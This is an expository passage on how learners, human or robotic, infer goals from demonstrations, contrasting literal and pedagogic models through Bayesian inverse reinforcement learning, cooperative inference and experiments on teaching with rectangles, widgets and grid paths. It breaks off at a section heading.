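# Literal and pedagogic models of human demonstrators

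## Acting, teaching and the two ways to read a demonstration

A demonstration is a sequence of actions that a child, an adult or a machine watches in order to learn something. Often the learner wants to know the aim behind the actions more than the actions themselves, and then much depends on whether the demonstrator was only doing the task or also trying to teach it. Psychologists have studied this difference in infants, children and adults. Roboticists have to make some assumption about it whenever they build a machine that infers what people want by watching them.

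*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between acting and teaching with two cooks preparing chicken. The first is only making dinner, so she works as efficiently as she can while keeping the raw meat away from other food. The second is cooking in front of a complete beginner, so she makes sure he sees her wash her hands thoroughly after touching the raw chicken, to convey that raw meat must not touch other ingredients. Both cooks want a safe dinner, but the second chooses some of her actions for what they will teach. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) similarly points out that a parent showing a child how to tie shoes slows down, exaggerates, and pauses at or repeats the key movements, and that these oddities are clues to which parts of the sequence are essential.

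The beginner in the kitchen can misjudge which cook he is watching. If the first cook grabs a blue chopping board because it was nearest, a beginner who believes he is getting a lesson may conclude that raw chicken belongs on blue boards. If the second cook scrubs her hands for a full minute, a beginner who believes she is just making dinner may think she is being fussy.

### Rewards, choices and inference

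Researchers make this exact with a small amount of probability theory. They begin with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome and so states what the person wants. For the cook, part of it might be

R(dinner on time, clean salad) = 10
R(dinner on time, raw juice on the salad) = −50

The idea that a person's goals always come down to maximising some such number goes back to the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. It does not hold unconditionally, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what goals have to be like for it to hold. In the same notation a demonstration d is a list of situations s, each with the action a that the person took in it:

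d = (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (sₖ, aₖ)

The learner sees d and wants to know R. The usual tool is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, gives the theorem behind it as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where H is a hypothesis and E the evidence. P(H), the prior, is how probable the learner took the hypothesis to be beforehand. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The left-hand side, the posterior, is how probable the learner should now take the hypothesis to be. Possibilities that conflict with the evidence drop to zero, and the learner scales up whatever remains until it sums to one again, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the procedure.

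To apply the theorem to behaviour, the learner needs a value for P(E | H): how likely is this person to do this, if that is what she wants? Most work on the subject answers with the Boltzmann choice rule, a model in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes still occur. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice from all the sequences of actions that the person could have carried out instead, which gives

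P(d | R) = exp(β × R(d)) / Σ exp(β × R(d′))

Here R(d) is the reward that d earns, the sum runs over every possible sequence d′, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. Suppose she has two routes home, one with reward 10 and the other with reward 9. With β = 0 she takes each half the time. With β = 1 she takes the better route about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 about 99%. If the two routes have exactly the same reward, she takes each half the time however large β is, which matters for the grass example below.

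Jeon and colleagues derive this curve for a person who settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. They assume that the person chooses perfectly well, and that her behaviour looks random only because the observer cannot see everything she sees. The learner's calculation is the same under both interpretations. The formula remains the default, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decisions in the methods that train AI systems on people's stated preferences.

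Put the choice rule into Bayes's theorem and the result is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour:

P(R | d) ∝ P(d | R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the learner computes the right-hand side for every candidate reward function and then rescales the results. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour, and the Boltzmann rule relaxes this to roughly optimal behaviour. Even under this rule, more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. Adding 100 to the value of every route home leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the learner cannot detect the 100 however much behaviour it observes. Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions can differ by more than a constant, fit the same behaviour perfectly, and still lead to different predictions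 once the surroundings change.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used trips recorded by Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide from a model of what travellers want in a route. Rawat and Rust say the model had 360 million parameters and used 110 million trips, in which travellers traded off factors including traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Probably few of those travellers chose a route to teach an algorithm their preferences, so a learner that treats their trips simply as attempts to get from one place to another is probably interpreting them correctly.

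Inverse reinforcement learning normally makes the same assumption everywhere. Ho and colleagues note in *Showing versus Doing* that its users typically suppose the expert to be doing the task and not intentionally showing how to do it. (The assumption that she is any good at it can fail too. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the case of a film viewer who samples many genres before she finds out that she likes thrillers. That is a separate problem from teaching, though it also misleads a learner that takes each choice at face value.)

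### Four roles

The terms used here come from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019). A literal human acts only to do the task well, without regard to any observer, and is described by the Boltzmann rule above. A literal learner interprets behaviour as if it came from a literal human, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to teach an observer, whom Milli and Dragan take her to assume is a literal learner. A pedagogic learner interprets behaviour as if it came from a pedagogic human. In principle, the human and the learner could keep reasoning about each other's reasoning forever. When the human a learner assumes differs from the one it is watching, the mismatch is called misspecification.

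Many papers call the pedagogic learner "pragmatic". Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, borrowed the word from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener asks why the speaker chose these words over others. A pedagogic learner reasons in a similar way about a demonstrator's actions. In an example from *Communication in Action*, a friend says that she ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. Strictly, that is true even if she ate all of it. But she is trying to inform you and would have said "all" if she had finished it, so you conclude that some is left.

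Other papers use different names for the same roles. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) contrasts "naive" with pedagogical teachers, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call the literal human a "solipsistic" expert and the literal learner a naïve one. Humans can also be pedagogic for different reasons. The cook with the beginner wants him to learn, while the human in the model of Fisac and colleagues just wants the shared task to go well, and she acts informatively to the extent that a better-informed robot will help her more.

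### The grass example

Milli and Dragan illustrate the two readings with a robot that has to find out whether people may walk on a patch of grass. The robot knows that the pavement is always allowed. It watches one person walk to her goal, which she can reach equally well by either surface if the grass is allowed. Suppose the robot's prior for "grass is allowed" is 1/2.

If the grass is off limits, a person of either kind keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal human has two equally good routes and takes each half the time. A fully pedagogic human always crosses the grass, because that is the one thing she can do to show that it is allowed. The chance of seeing her on the pavement is therefore:

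| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Grass is allowed | 1/2 | 0 |
| Grass is off limits | 1 | 1 |

Now the person walks along the pavement. The literal learner uses the first column:

P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

The pedagogic learner uses the second:

P(allowed | pavement) = (0 × 1/2) / (0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0

The two learners saw the same walk and started from the same prior, but the pedagogic learner's inference is stronger because it draws more on what the person did not do. To a literal learner, an unused lawn is weak evidence, since someone who wasn't thinking about an observer would leave it unused half the time even if walking on it were allowed. A pedagogic learner expects that the person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so her staying on the pavement suggests that it isn't. The listener in the pizza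 example reasons the same way in taking "some" to mean "not all".

The pedagogic learner's belief that the grass is allowed falls to zero only if the teacher always picks the best demonstration. *Showing versus Doing* also gives a formula for less consistent teachers. At one setting, the teacher picks each demonstration in proportion to how strongly a literal learner would believe the truth after seeing it, which psychologists call Bayesian teaching. When the grass is allowed, crossing it would bring the literal learner's belief in the truth to 1 and keeping to the pavement would bring it to 1/3, so this teacher crosses the grass three times in four. A pedagogic learner who expects this kind of teacher, and sees her keep to the pavement, ends with a belief of 1/5 that the grass is allowed.

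Suppose next that the pedagogic learner is wrong about the person. The grass is allowed, and she is a literal human who happened to take the pavement. The learner is now certain of something false and has no way to correct itself. If she crosses the grass tomorrow, she will do something to which the learner assigns zero probability, and because Bayes's theorem divides by the probability of the evidence, the update is undefined. (Models with some noise in the human's choices, such as the Boltzmann rule with a finite β, avoid dividing by zero, though a learner can still be far too confident.) A literal learner would also have moved towards the wrong answer, but it would keep a third of its belief on the right one, and seeing her cross the grass once would correct it.

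The opposite mistake, where a literal learner watches a pedagogic human, is milder here. Suppose the grass is off limits and the human keeps to the pavement to show this. Although she has been as clear as she can be, the learner still gives 1/3 to "grass is allowed". A second walk along the pavement would bring that down to 1/5 and a third to 1/9, so the learner does learn the rule, but slowly. If the grass is allowed, nothing is lost, because she crosses it and either learner becomes certain.

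The milder case can still do harm, depending largely on the prior. If both learners start at even odds and have to guess after one walk on the pavement, both say that the grass is off limits. If they start at 3/4 for "allowed" instead, the literal learner is still at 3/5 after the walk and guesses wrong, while the pedagogic learner is at 0 and guesses right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove more generally that when one goal leaves the person a single best action, and a rival goal makes that action one of two equally good ones, a literal learner's belief in the first goal has a ceiling after one observation, however rational it takes her to be. In the grass example, a literal learner that starts with more than 2/3 on "allowed" will still favour it after the walk, and nothing the person could have done in that one walk would have changed this.

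Researchers disagree about which assumption a designer should make when she cannot be sure whether the human is simply acting or teaching. Milli and Dragan argue that the literal reading is safer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the pragmatic reading makes a robot more responsive to a person's cues, even where its model of that person is inaccurate.

The grass example stipulates how each kind of human behaves, so it leaves several questions open. Do people change what they do when they are teaching, and in the way the pedagogic model predicts? If they do, how much does a learner gain by expecting it, and how much does it lose if it expects a lesson when the person was only walking home? Can a learner tell the two apart from the behaviour itself, or from something around it, such as a glance or a spoken name? *Communication in Action* allows for an observer who is unsure and keeps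 both readings open. An observer who gave even odds to a literal and a fully pedagogic human, and saw her walk along the pavement, would assign a probability of 1/5 to "grass is allowed". Evidence that she was literal would move that figure towards 1/3, and evidence that she was pedagogic would move it towards 0.

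## Choosing examples to teach a concept: the rectangle game

The teacher in the grass example, who crosses the lawn three times in four, follows a formula that psychologists had already worked out for a simpler kind of teaching, in which the teacher only picks examples. A parent does this when she points out dogs to a toddler. Examples are easier to study than actions, because someone who is only picking examples has no goal besides helping the learner.

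Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, set out the theory and tested it in three experiments. (Shafto and Goodman had presented a preliminary version in 2008.) They observe that most theories of learning treat examples as arriving more or less at random. Suppose a child is learning the word "cat". Under weak sampling, someone picks any object in the room, perhaps a desk, and truthfully tells the child whether it is a cat. Under strong sampling, someone picks at random among the cats. Strong sampling gives the child more information, because any one example is less likely to come up if the word covers many things, so she can favour narrow meanings over broad ones. Under both kinds of sampling, the person picks the example without considering whether it would help her learn.

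### Two linked equations

A helpful teacher thinks about what the learner will conclude. Shafto and colleagues express this as

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

where h is the concept and d is a set of examples that are true of it. For each such set, the teacher works out how strongly the learner would believe in the right concept after seeing it, and she favours the sets that produce stronger belief. The learner knows that she does this and applies Bayes's theorem to her choice:

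P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The number α measures how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. (The first equation is in fact the Boltzmann rule again, with the logarithm of the learner's belief as the reward and α in place of β.) The grass example shows what it does. When the grass is allowed, a literal learner's belief in the truth is 1 after a crossing and 1/3 after a walk on the pavement, which gives:

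| α | Chance that the teacher takes the pavement although the grass is allowed | Pedagogic learner's belief in "allowed" after seeing the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 1/11 |
| 5 | 1/244 | 1/245 |

At α = 0 the teacher ignores the learner and picks at random from the true examples, so the pedagogic learner draws the same inference as the literal one. Setting α to 1 gives Bayesian teaching, which Shafto and colleagues use throughout their paper. As α grows, the teacher comes closer to always picking the best example, but they point out that this is ideal only if she knows exactly how the learner thinks. A teacher who spreads her choices over several good examples suffers less if she is wrong about the learner.

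The two equations are circular because the teacher's choice depends on the learner's inference, which depends on the teacher's choice. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, compute what a learner would infer from them, compute what a teacher would pick for that learner, and repeat both computations until the numbers stop changing. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one this procedure reaches.

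Shafto and colleagues consider a small case that amounts to a line of three cells. The teacher has an unbroken segment in mind and marks two cells as inside or outside it. There are six possible segments and twelve possible marked pairs, three of which are true of any given segment. If the segment is the whole line and the teacher marks the left and middle cells as inside, the learner gives the whole line a probability of 1/2, because the segment might end at the middle cell. If the teacher marks both ends as inside, only the whole line fits. After one round of reasoning, the teacher therefore marks both ends half the time and uses each of the other two pairs a quarter of the time.

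The same line also shows how a learner can infer whether an unmarked cell is inside. Suppose the teacher marks the left cell as inside and the right cell as outside. A literal learner can't tell whether the middle cell is inside, so it splits its belief evenly between a one-cell and a two-cell segment. But a teacher with only the left cell in mind could have marked either of two other pairs that would have identified the segment, while a teacher with the two left cells in mind had no better pair available. After one round of this reasoning, the learner gives 5/8 to the longer segment, and further rounds bring it close to certainty.

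### What teachers and learners did with rectangles

The rectangle game is the same problem in two dimensions. Seventy-three students at the University of Louisville took part, and eighteen of them began as teachers. Each teacher saw a rectangle on a square board and clicked on points to help someone else work out where it was. A green circle marked each click inside the rectangle, and a red cross marked each click outside it. The most informative trials were the 30 in which teachers picked exactly two points.

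The theory predicts that teachers will put inside points in opposite corners of the rectangle. A learner who expects corners will draw the tightest rectangle around the two points, so a teacher who expects her to do that should click corners. Outside points should sit just beyond an edge, where they rule out larger rectangles. A teacher picking at random would scatter both kinds of points.

The teachers did what the theory predicts. Shafto and colleagues divided each rectangle into a three-by-three grid and found that, after adjusting for area, the corner cells accounted for 87% of the points inside the rectangle. They also divided the space between the rectangle and the edge of the board into near, middle and far bands. The near band accounted for 97% of the points outside the rectangle, the middle band for 3% and the far band for none.

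Next, everyone played the learner. The 18 former teachers and another 26 students saw marked points that they were told a teacher had chosen to be helpful, then drew the rectangle they thought was correct. The experimenters had actually generated the points. The remaining 29 students clicked on two points of their own choosing, found out whether each was inside the correct rectangle, and then drew their guess.

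Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners when both were inside, and drew an edge close to a point that was outside. Students without a teacher did neither. The results were less consistent when one point was inside and the other outside. Former teachers still put the inside point towards a corner, but the 26 students who had never taught did the opposite, as did the students without a teacher.

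A learner who expects helpful examples needs far fewer of them. Shafto and colleagues calculate that a learner who assumes the points are chosen at random needs six particular points to be certain of the rectangle, four just outside it and two inside, and might wait a long time for them. A learner who expects a teacher to choose the points can make a strong guess from two.

The comparison has a weakness, though. The students without a teacher picked their own points, so they differed from the other students both in what they saw and in what they believed about it. A student who doesn't know where the rectangle is has no reason to click on its corners. The paper's second experiment removes this problem.

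### The same examples with a different story

The second experiment used "widgets", cards showing a horizontal line whose length varied around an average. Twenty-eight students at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at 27 widgets and picked three to teach someone else about the lengths. Three widgets picked at random would mostly be of medium length. Nearly half of the students picked one short, one medium and one long, as the theory predicts.

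Another 84 people then saw three widgets and rated how likely various other lines were to be widgets. Some saw sets that the earlier students had picked, and others saw random sets. Independently, the experimenters told half of the people that a teacher had picked the widgets and the other half that the widgets had been picked at random. People who were told about a teacher generalised less broadly, whichever kind of set they saw. Since the belief about where the examples came from had an effect by itself, this is better evidence than the rectangle game that people interpret examples differently when they think someone is teaching.

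In the third experiment, 86 Louisville students learned about sets of three events that could cause one another, though not reliably. In some sets one event caused the other two, in some two events each caused the third, and in some the events formed a chain. Students who taught chose which event to trigger on each of two turns in front of a learner, and their choices correlated with the theory's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.97. Learners then saw results that fitted two structures equally well. For example, if a teacher triggers the same event twice and all three events occur both times, that event might cause both of the others or start a chain. But someone teaching a chain would have triggered the middle event on her second turn, so the learner can conclude that it is not a chain. Learners who thought they were watching a teacher leaned further towards this conclusion than those who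 thought they were watching somebody explore, although the difference just missed statistical significance among learners who had not taught first (p = 0.054).

Which examples teach well also depends on how clearly the learner can see them. In an earlier experiment by Avrahami and others, people taught a boundary between shapes that were hard to tell apart. They picked examples well away from the boundary, unlike the teachers who clicked just outside a rectangle. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this pattern by giving their simulated learner imprecise perception. An example near the boundary doesn't help a learner who might see it as lying on the other side.

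### Repeating the reasoning on the grass

So far the grass example has stopped after one round of Bayesian teaching, which lowered the learner's belief in "allowed" after a walk on the pavement from 1/3 to 1/5. The next teacher anticipates the learner at 1/5. When the grass is allowed, she weighs a crossing at 1 and the pavement at 1/5, so she takes the pavement with probability

(1/5) / (1 + 1/5) = 1/6

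and the learner who anticipates her arrives at

(1/6) / (1/6 + 1) = 1/7

The sequence continues 1/9, 1/11 and so on towards 0. If the teacher and learner could go on forever, the learner would be certain, just as if the teacher had always picked the best demonstration from the start. But the values fall slowly, and the fiftieth is still 1/101.

In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) work through the same table of possibilities with the roles of teacher and learner swapped, and get the same fractions. They call the pair of linked equations at α = 1 cooperative inference, and they noticed that solving them is an old problem in linear algebra. If the table has a row for each demonstration and a column for each hypothesis, and all hypotheses are equally probable beforehand, the learner's step rescales each row to sum to 1 and the teacher's step rescales each column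 to sum to 1. Alternating these steps is called matrix scaling, or Sinkhorn iteration, and Sinkhorn and Knopp proved in 1967 the conditions under which it converges.

For a square table, the recursion converges if each hypothesis can be paired with a different demonstration that is possible under it. Yang and colleagues prove that teaching becomes perfect exactly when there is only one way to do this. The grass example has only one, which pairs crossing with "allowed" and taking the pavement with "off limits". The reverse pairing would need someone to cross when the grass is off limits, which the example rules out. The learner's belief in the truth averages 2/3 when both the human and the learner are literal, and reaches 1 with the full recursion.

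The rectangle game requires a more general result because its table is far from square. Shafto and colleagues simulated the game on a six-by-six grid, with 196 possible rectangles and 5,040 possible marked pairs. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proves that the alternation settles for a table of any shape, as long as no row or column is all zeros.

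They also prove that some entries in the table have no effect on the final answer. In the grass example, the recursion ends in certainty whether a literal human takes the pavement half the time or nine times in ten when the grass is allowed, as long as she sometimes crosses. The zero in the table, her chance of crossing when the grass is off limits, matters much more. Suppose that chance is one in ten instead. Both pairings are then possible, and the learner's belief in "allowed" after a walk on the pavement settles at 0.25 instead of 0. Its average belief in the truth rises only from about 0.60 to 0.63. Even if she trespasses one time in a hundred, the belief in "allowed" settles at about 0.09.

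This is partly because the equations ignore the drawbacks of giving an example. At α = 1, the teacher in the one-in-ten case therefore trespasses a quarter of the time to teach that trespassing is forbidden. The omission, which hardly matters when the examples are clicks on a board, matters a lot when they are actions with consequences.

### When teacher and learner start from different beliefs

The grass sequence tends to 0 only if the learner starts at even odds or lower. Suppose both parties know that the learner starts at 3/4 for "allowed". After a walk on the pavement, its belief goes 0.60, 0.53, 0.51 and settles at 1/2. In general, a learner that starts at p above 1/2 ends at 2p − 1. A literal learner who started at 3/4 would still believe the truth fairly strongly after seeing the pavement, so a teacher with α = 1 has less need to cross. Her staying on the pavement is therefore weaker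 evidence for the learner.

Suppose the teacher is wrong about the learner's initial belief. The grass is off limits, so she keeps to the pavement. She thinks the learner started with a probability of 0.5 that the grass was allowed and is now certain that it isn't. In fact, the learner started at 0.75, assumed that she knew this, and ended at 0.5. If it had started at 0.55, it would have ended at 0.10, close to what she expected.

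In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove that this holds in general. As the differences between the two parties' starting beliefs shrink to zero, so does the effect of those differences on the outcome. They treat communication as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of transforming one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. This let them extend the theory to hypotheses that are not equally probable beforehand.

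The theorem guarantees little about larger differences, so Wang and colleagues also ran simulations. They gave teacher and learner the same table, altered 3% of the entries for one of them, and measured how often the learner still inferred the right concept. As the alterations grew, full recursion remained more reliable than a single round. They then varied how strongly the parties favoured the best examples, using a parameter that plays much the same role as α. Strong favouring works very well when both parties have the same table, but it can fail completely when their tables differ enough that each party pairs examples with concepts differently. This supports Shafto and colleagues' preference for a teacher who spreads her choices across examples.

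A teacher can also try to find out what the learner believes. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) compares ways of choosing examples for simulated students of fractions, English word forms and mathematical functions. A method that infers what the student already believes did better than standard Bayesian teaching in all three subjects. Starting beliefs matter less when there are many lessons. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) covers the standard result that ordinary Bayesian learners eventually reach the truth from any starting beliefs that rule nothing out. Their speed depends on how easily they can confuse the truth with the closest alternative.

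### Do people reason this deeply?

Shafto and colleagues use their equations to describe the end result of good reasoning, and they allow that people may reach it by a quite different route. They don't claim that a student clicking on a rectangle thinks about what a learner would think about what a teacher would think, fifty times over. That would be hard to believe, and they acknowledge that carrying out the recursion literally would be extremely demanding.

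In the rectangle game, students who had taught first showed all three of the effects that the theory predicts for learners, while students who had not taught showed two. In the causal experiment, those who had taught first showed all four predicted effects, and the others again showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have just picked examples remember their choices and, when they become learners, rely on that memory instead of working through the recursion. If so, the recursion in the equations partly stands in for learners' experience of teaching.

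Most models in the field stop the recursion early. Of the seven that Wang and colleagues list, only two run it until it settles. The others stop after a round or two, including the model by Fisac and colleagues of a robot and a human who share a task. Behavioural data often can't distinguish between the two approaches. For example, both a single round and the full recursion correctly predict that people who hear that "some" of three apples are red will take this to mean "not all". Wang and colleagues argue that number words favour the full recursion, since people take "two of the apples are red" to mean exactly two, and a single round predicts much more doubt. But their comparison assumed a teacher who only mildly favours the best word. A teacher who strongly favoured it would nearly always say the exact number after a single round too.

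There is good evidence that one round of reasoning about what the other person will infer is often enough. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) had 60 people place identical-looking keys on trays in a small maze so that a stranger could work out which key opened which door. A model of a literal designer, who puts each key wherever it makes the walk shortest, correlated with people's placements at only 0.32. A model of a designer who also considers what a literal user would infer from each placement reached 0.95. Another 50 people saw these mazes and guessed which door each key opened. When the key in one maze lay midway between two doors, people favoured the second door, apparently because a helpful designer with a key to the first would have used a tray on that side.

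The evidence about the guessers is weaker. A literal model, which assumes only that keys lie near their doors, already correlated with people's guesses at 0.91, and the pragmatic model raised this to 0.95. Ying and colleagues chose each model's settings for the best fit. They did not try deeper recursion, so their result cannot show that people stop at one round of it. In one maze, some designers behaved more like literal ones.

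Other experiments suggest that people differ in how much they think about the learner. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024) tested 312 adults online and found that teachers picked examples to suit what their learners already knew, and adjusted them as the learners responded. This requires a model of the particular learner, though not necessarily many rounds of reasoning about her. In *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, Harootonian and colleagues (2024) found that some people do effortful reasoning about the learner without prompting, while others rely on simple rules of thumb.

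Human teachers may also know things that the equations leave out. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), people taught short patterns that a learner could recombine into longer sequences. The theory predicts that teachers will prefer simple examples, because these have fewer alternative interpretations, and that learners will recover the patterns better from them. Both predictions held, the second in an experiment with 295 people. But learners did best with human teachers' sequences, and less well with those the model generated.

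## Showing versus doing: people moving across coloured tiles

Most demonstrators have a task to do as well as a lesson to teach, unlike someone clicking on a rectangle. In *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 paper at the machine-learning conference NIPS, Ho and colleagues extended the theory of Shafto and colleagues from examples to actions. They had people move a marker around a small grid, either just to play the game or also to teach it. In 2018 and 2021 they published better models of the same behaviour and measured what observers learned from it.

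### Choosing a path for what it reveals

The 2016 model treats a whole path through the grid as a single example. It lists the possible paths up to a maximum length and calculates the probability that someone who was only doing the task would take each path under each possible reward function. Bayes's theorem then gives what a literal observer would conclude from each path. The teacher chooses among the paths according to the teacher's equation from the rectangle game, with a path in place of a set of points.

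Ho and colleagues prove with a small example that such a teacher will prefer one route over another that is just as short. A person could be heading for X, diagonally ahead on her left, or Y, diagonally ahead on her right. She can reach X by stepping left and then forward (the outer route), or forward and then left (the inner route). Both are equally good if she only wants to get to X. But someone heading for Y might also step forward first, then slip and end up at X. Someone heading for Y would hardly ever step left first, so the teacher prefers the outer route to show that her goal is X.

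Suppose a person makes each of the two useful first moves 45% of the time and the useless one 10% of the time. Suppose also that she gets her second move right 90% of the time, and otherwise steps into the wrong goal if it is next to her.

| Route to X | Chance if she wants X | Chance if she wants Y | Literal observer's belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.5% | 1% | 98% |
| Inner | 40.5% | 4.5% | 90% |

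With α = 1, a teacher who wants to show X takes the outer route 49% of the time and the inner route 45%. She walks to Y the other 6% of the time, because the formula includes no reward for arriving. With α = 20, she takes the outer route 83% of the time.

When Ho and colleagues submitted the paper, one reviewer asked why the route should matter when the goals were far apart and easy to distinguish. In the example it matters a little, because an observer who allows for slips still has a 10% doubt after seeing someone arrive by the inner route. It wasn't obvious that real people would bother for so small a gain.

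Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed data from 59. The grid had three possible goals, and in each round the experimenters told every participant which one held the reward. They paid one group for reaching it. They told the other group that a partner who didn't know the reward's location would see their moves, and that their bonus depended on how well the partner did.

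For two of the goals, one route showed the goal more clearly than the other. People with a partner took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 rounds (about 61%), compared with 1.05 (35%) for people without one (p < 0.001). Teaching changed people's choices, but people with a partner still passed up the clearer route about two times in five, as a teacher with a modest α would.

The model predicts no difference for the third goal, but there was one. People with a partner were more likely to zigzag towards it, changing direction more than once in an average of 0.83 rounds, compared with 0.26 for people without a partner. Ho and colleagues suggest that a zigzag is the closest thing on a grid to walking straight at a diagonal target. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and other accounts of signalling could also explain it. Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025) argue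 in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* that people without a common language signal their goals by breaking shared expectations about the physical world, which a zigzag also does.

### Safe and dangerous colours

A demonstrator hardly needs to teach a learner who will face exactly the same task, because he can copy her moves. Ho and colleagues point out in *Communication in Action* that showing differs from doing only when the learner has to learn something he can use elsewhere. In the second 2016 experiment, the partner would play on a different grid, so copying would not help him.

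Reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe, with no effect on the score, or dangerous, in which case each visit lost the player 2 points. This gave eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practised as a learner, finding out by trial and error which colours were safe, then applying this on a new grid. Ho and colleagues then told everyone which colours were safe in each round. They also told one group that a partner would watch them and then play elsewhere, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus. They analysed data from 58 people, 29 in each group.

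| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first coloured tile | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were only playing took efficient routes, while those who were showing went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth between two safe colours. The two groups earned about the same number of points (p = 0.80).

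That last result is weaker evidence of what people give up to teach than it seems. As a reviewer of Ho and colleagues observed, a long path over safe tiles earns as much as a short one in this game, so the teachers lost only a few seconds. By contrast, a cook who washes her hands twice for a beginner's benefit delays dinner.

Another reviewer wondered whether the teachers had just behaved more randomly, since someone who wanders also visits more colours and crosses her own path. In the published version, Ho and colleagues set the randomness in the model of doing to whatever level fitted best. The model of showing still fitted the teachers better, and the model of doing fitted the other group better.

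They also gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, a literal learner that searches for the tile values that make the observed behaviour most probable. The algorithm could assign a tile any penalty, whereas the people knew that the only possibilities were 0 and −2. It still came closer to the true values when it learned from people who were showing than from people who were simply doing the task, and the same was true for paths that the two models generated.

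A literal learner can gain from teaching that it does not expect. Someone who crosses only white tiles on her way to the goal reveals little about orange ones. Looping over orange tiles looks strange to a literal learner, but it would be a far worse mistake if each visit lost her 2 points than if it lost her none, so the learner still takes the loop as evidence that orange is safe.

### Planning over the observer's beliefs

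The 2016 model has some awkward features. It needs a list of complete paths, it leaves the cost of a path out of the teacher's choice, and it cannot easily handle a world where actions have uncertain results. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a model in which the demonstrator plans one step at a time and keeps track of two things, where she is and what a literal observer believes so far. Each move changes her position and, through Bayes's theorem, also changes the observer's belief. The reward for a move is

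R_show = R + κ × (b′ − b)

where R is the ordinary task reward, b is the observer's belief in the true reward function before the move, b′ is his belief after it, and κ measures how much she cares about teaching. With κ = 0 she is a literal human. Because the formula rewards changes in belief, she gains nothing by misleading the observer and then correcting him. Rewards that come later also count for less, so dawdling has a cost.

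This model gives a natural explanation of looping. Apart from random slips, someone who is only doing the task makes the same choice whenever she stands on the same tile. A person who loops turns back from a tile the first time and moves on the next. A demonstrator who plans over the observer's beliefs has a reason to change her choice, because the observer has learned something between the two visits.

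Suppose she stands on a white tile with a safe orange tile ahead of her and the goal just beyond it. The observer initially thinks orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. He expects someone in her position to step onto orange half the time if it is safe and one time in ten if it is dangerous, and he learns nothing about orange from her other moves. Her first step onto orange raises his belief that it is safe from 1/2 to 5/6. If she steps back and then onto orange again, his belief rises to 25/26, and a third step onto orange raises it to 125/126. In their 2021 simulations, Ho and colleagues set κ to 10 and shrank a reward by 5% for each step of delay. With those settings, her total if she goes straight to the goal is 10 × (5/6 − 1/2) + 0.95 × 10 = 12.83.

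| Loops before the goal | Observer's final belief that orange is safe | Her total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 12.83 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 13.06 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 12.48 |

The demonstrator does best to make one loop, because a second isn't worth the delay. If κ were 5, she would do best to go straight to the goal.

Ho and colleagues fitted this model to the paths from 2016 and compared it with a model that left out the observer. It explained the paths better for seven of the eight reward functions when people were showing, but for only one when they were just playing. In the 2021 paper, they fitted each person separately. Planning over beliefs greatly improved the fit for the showing group, but the improvement for the other group was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The average estimate of κ was 5.3 for people who were showing and 2.6 for people who were not.

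### What observers gained

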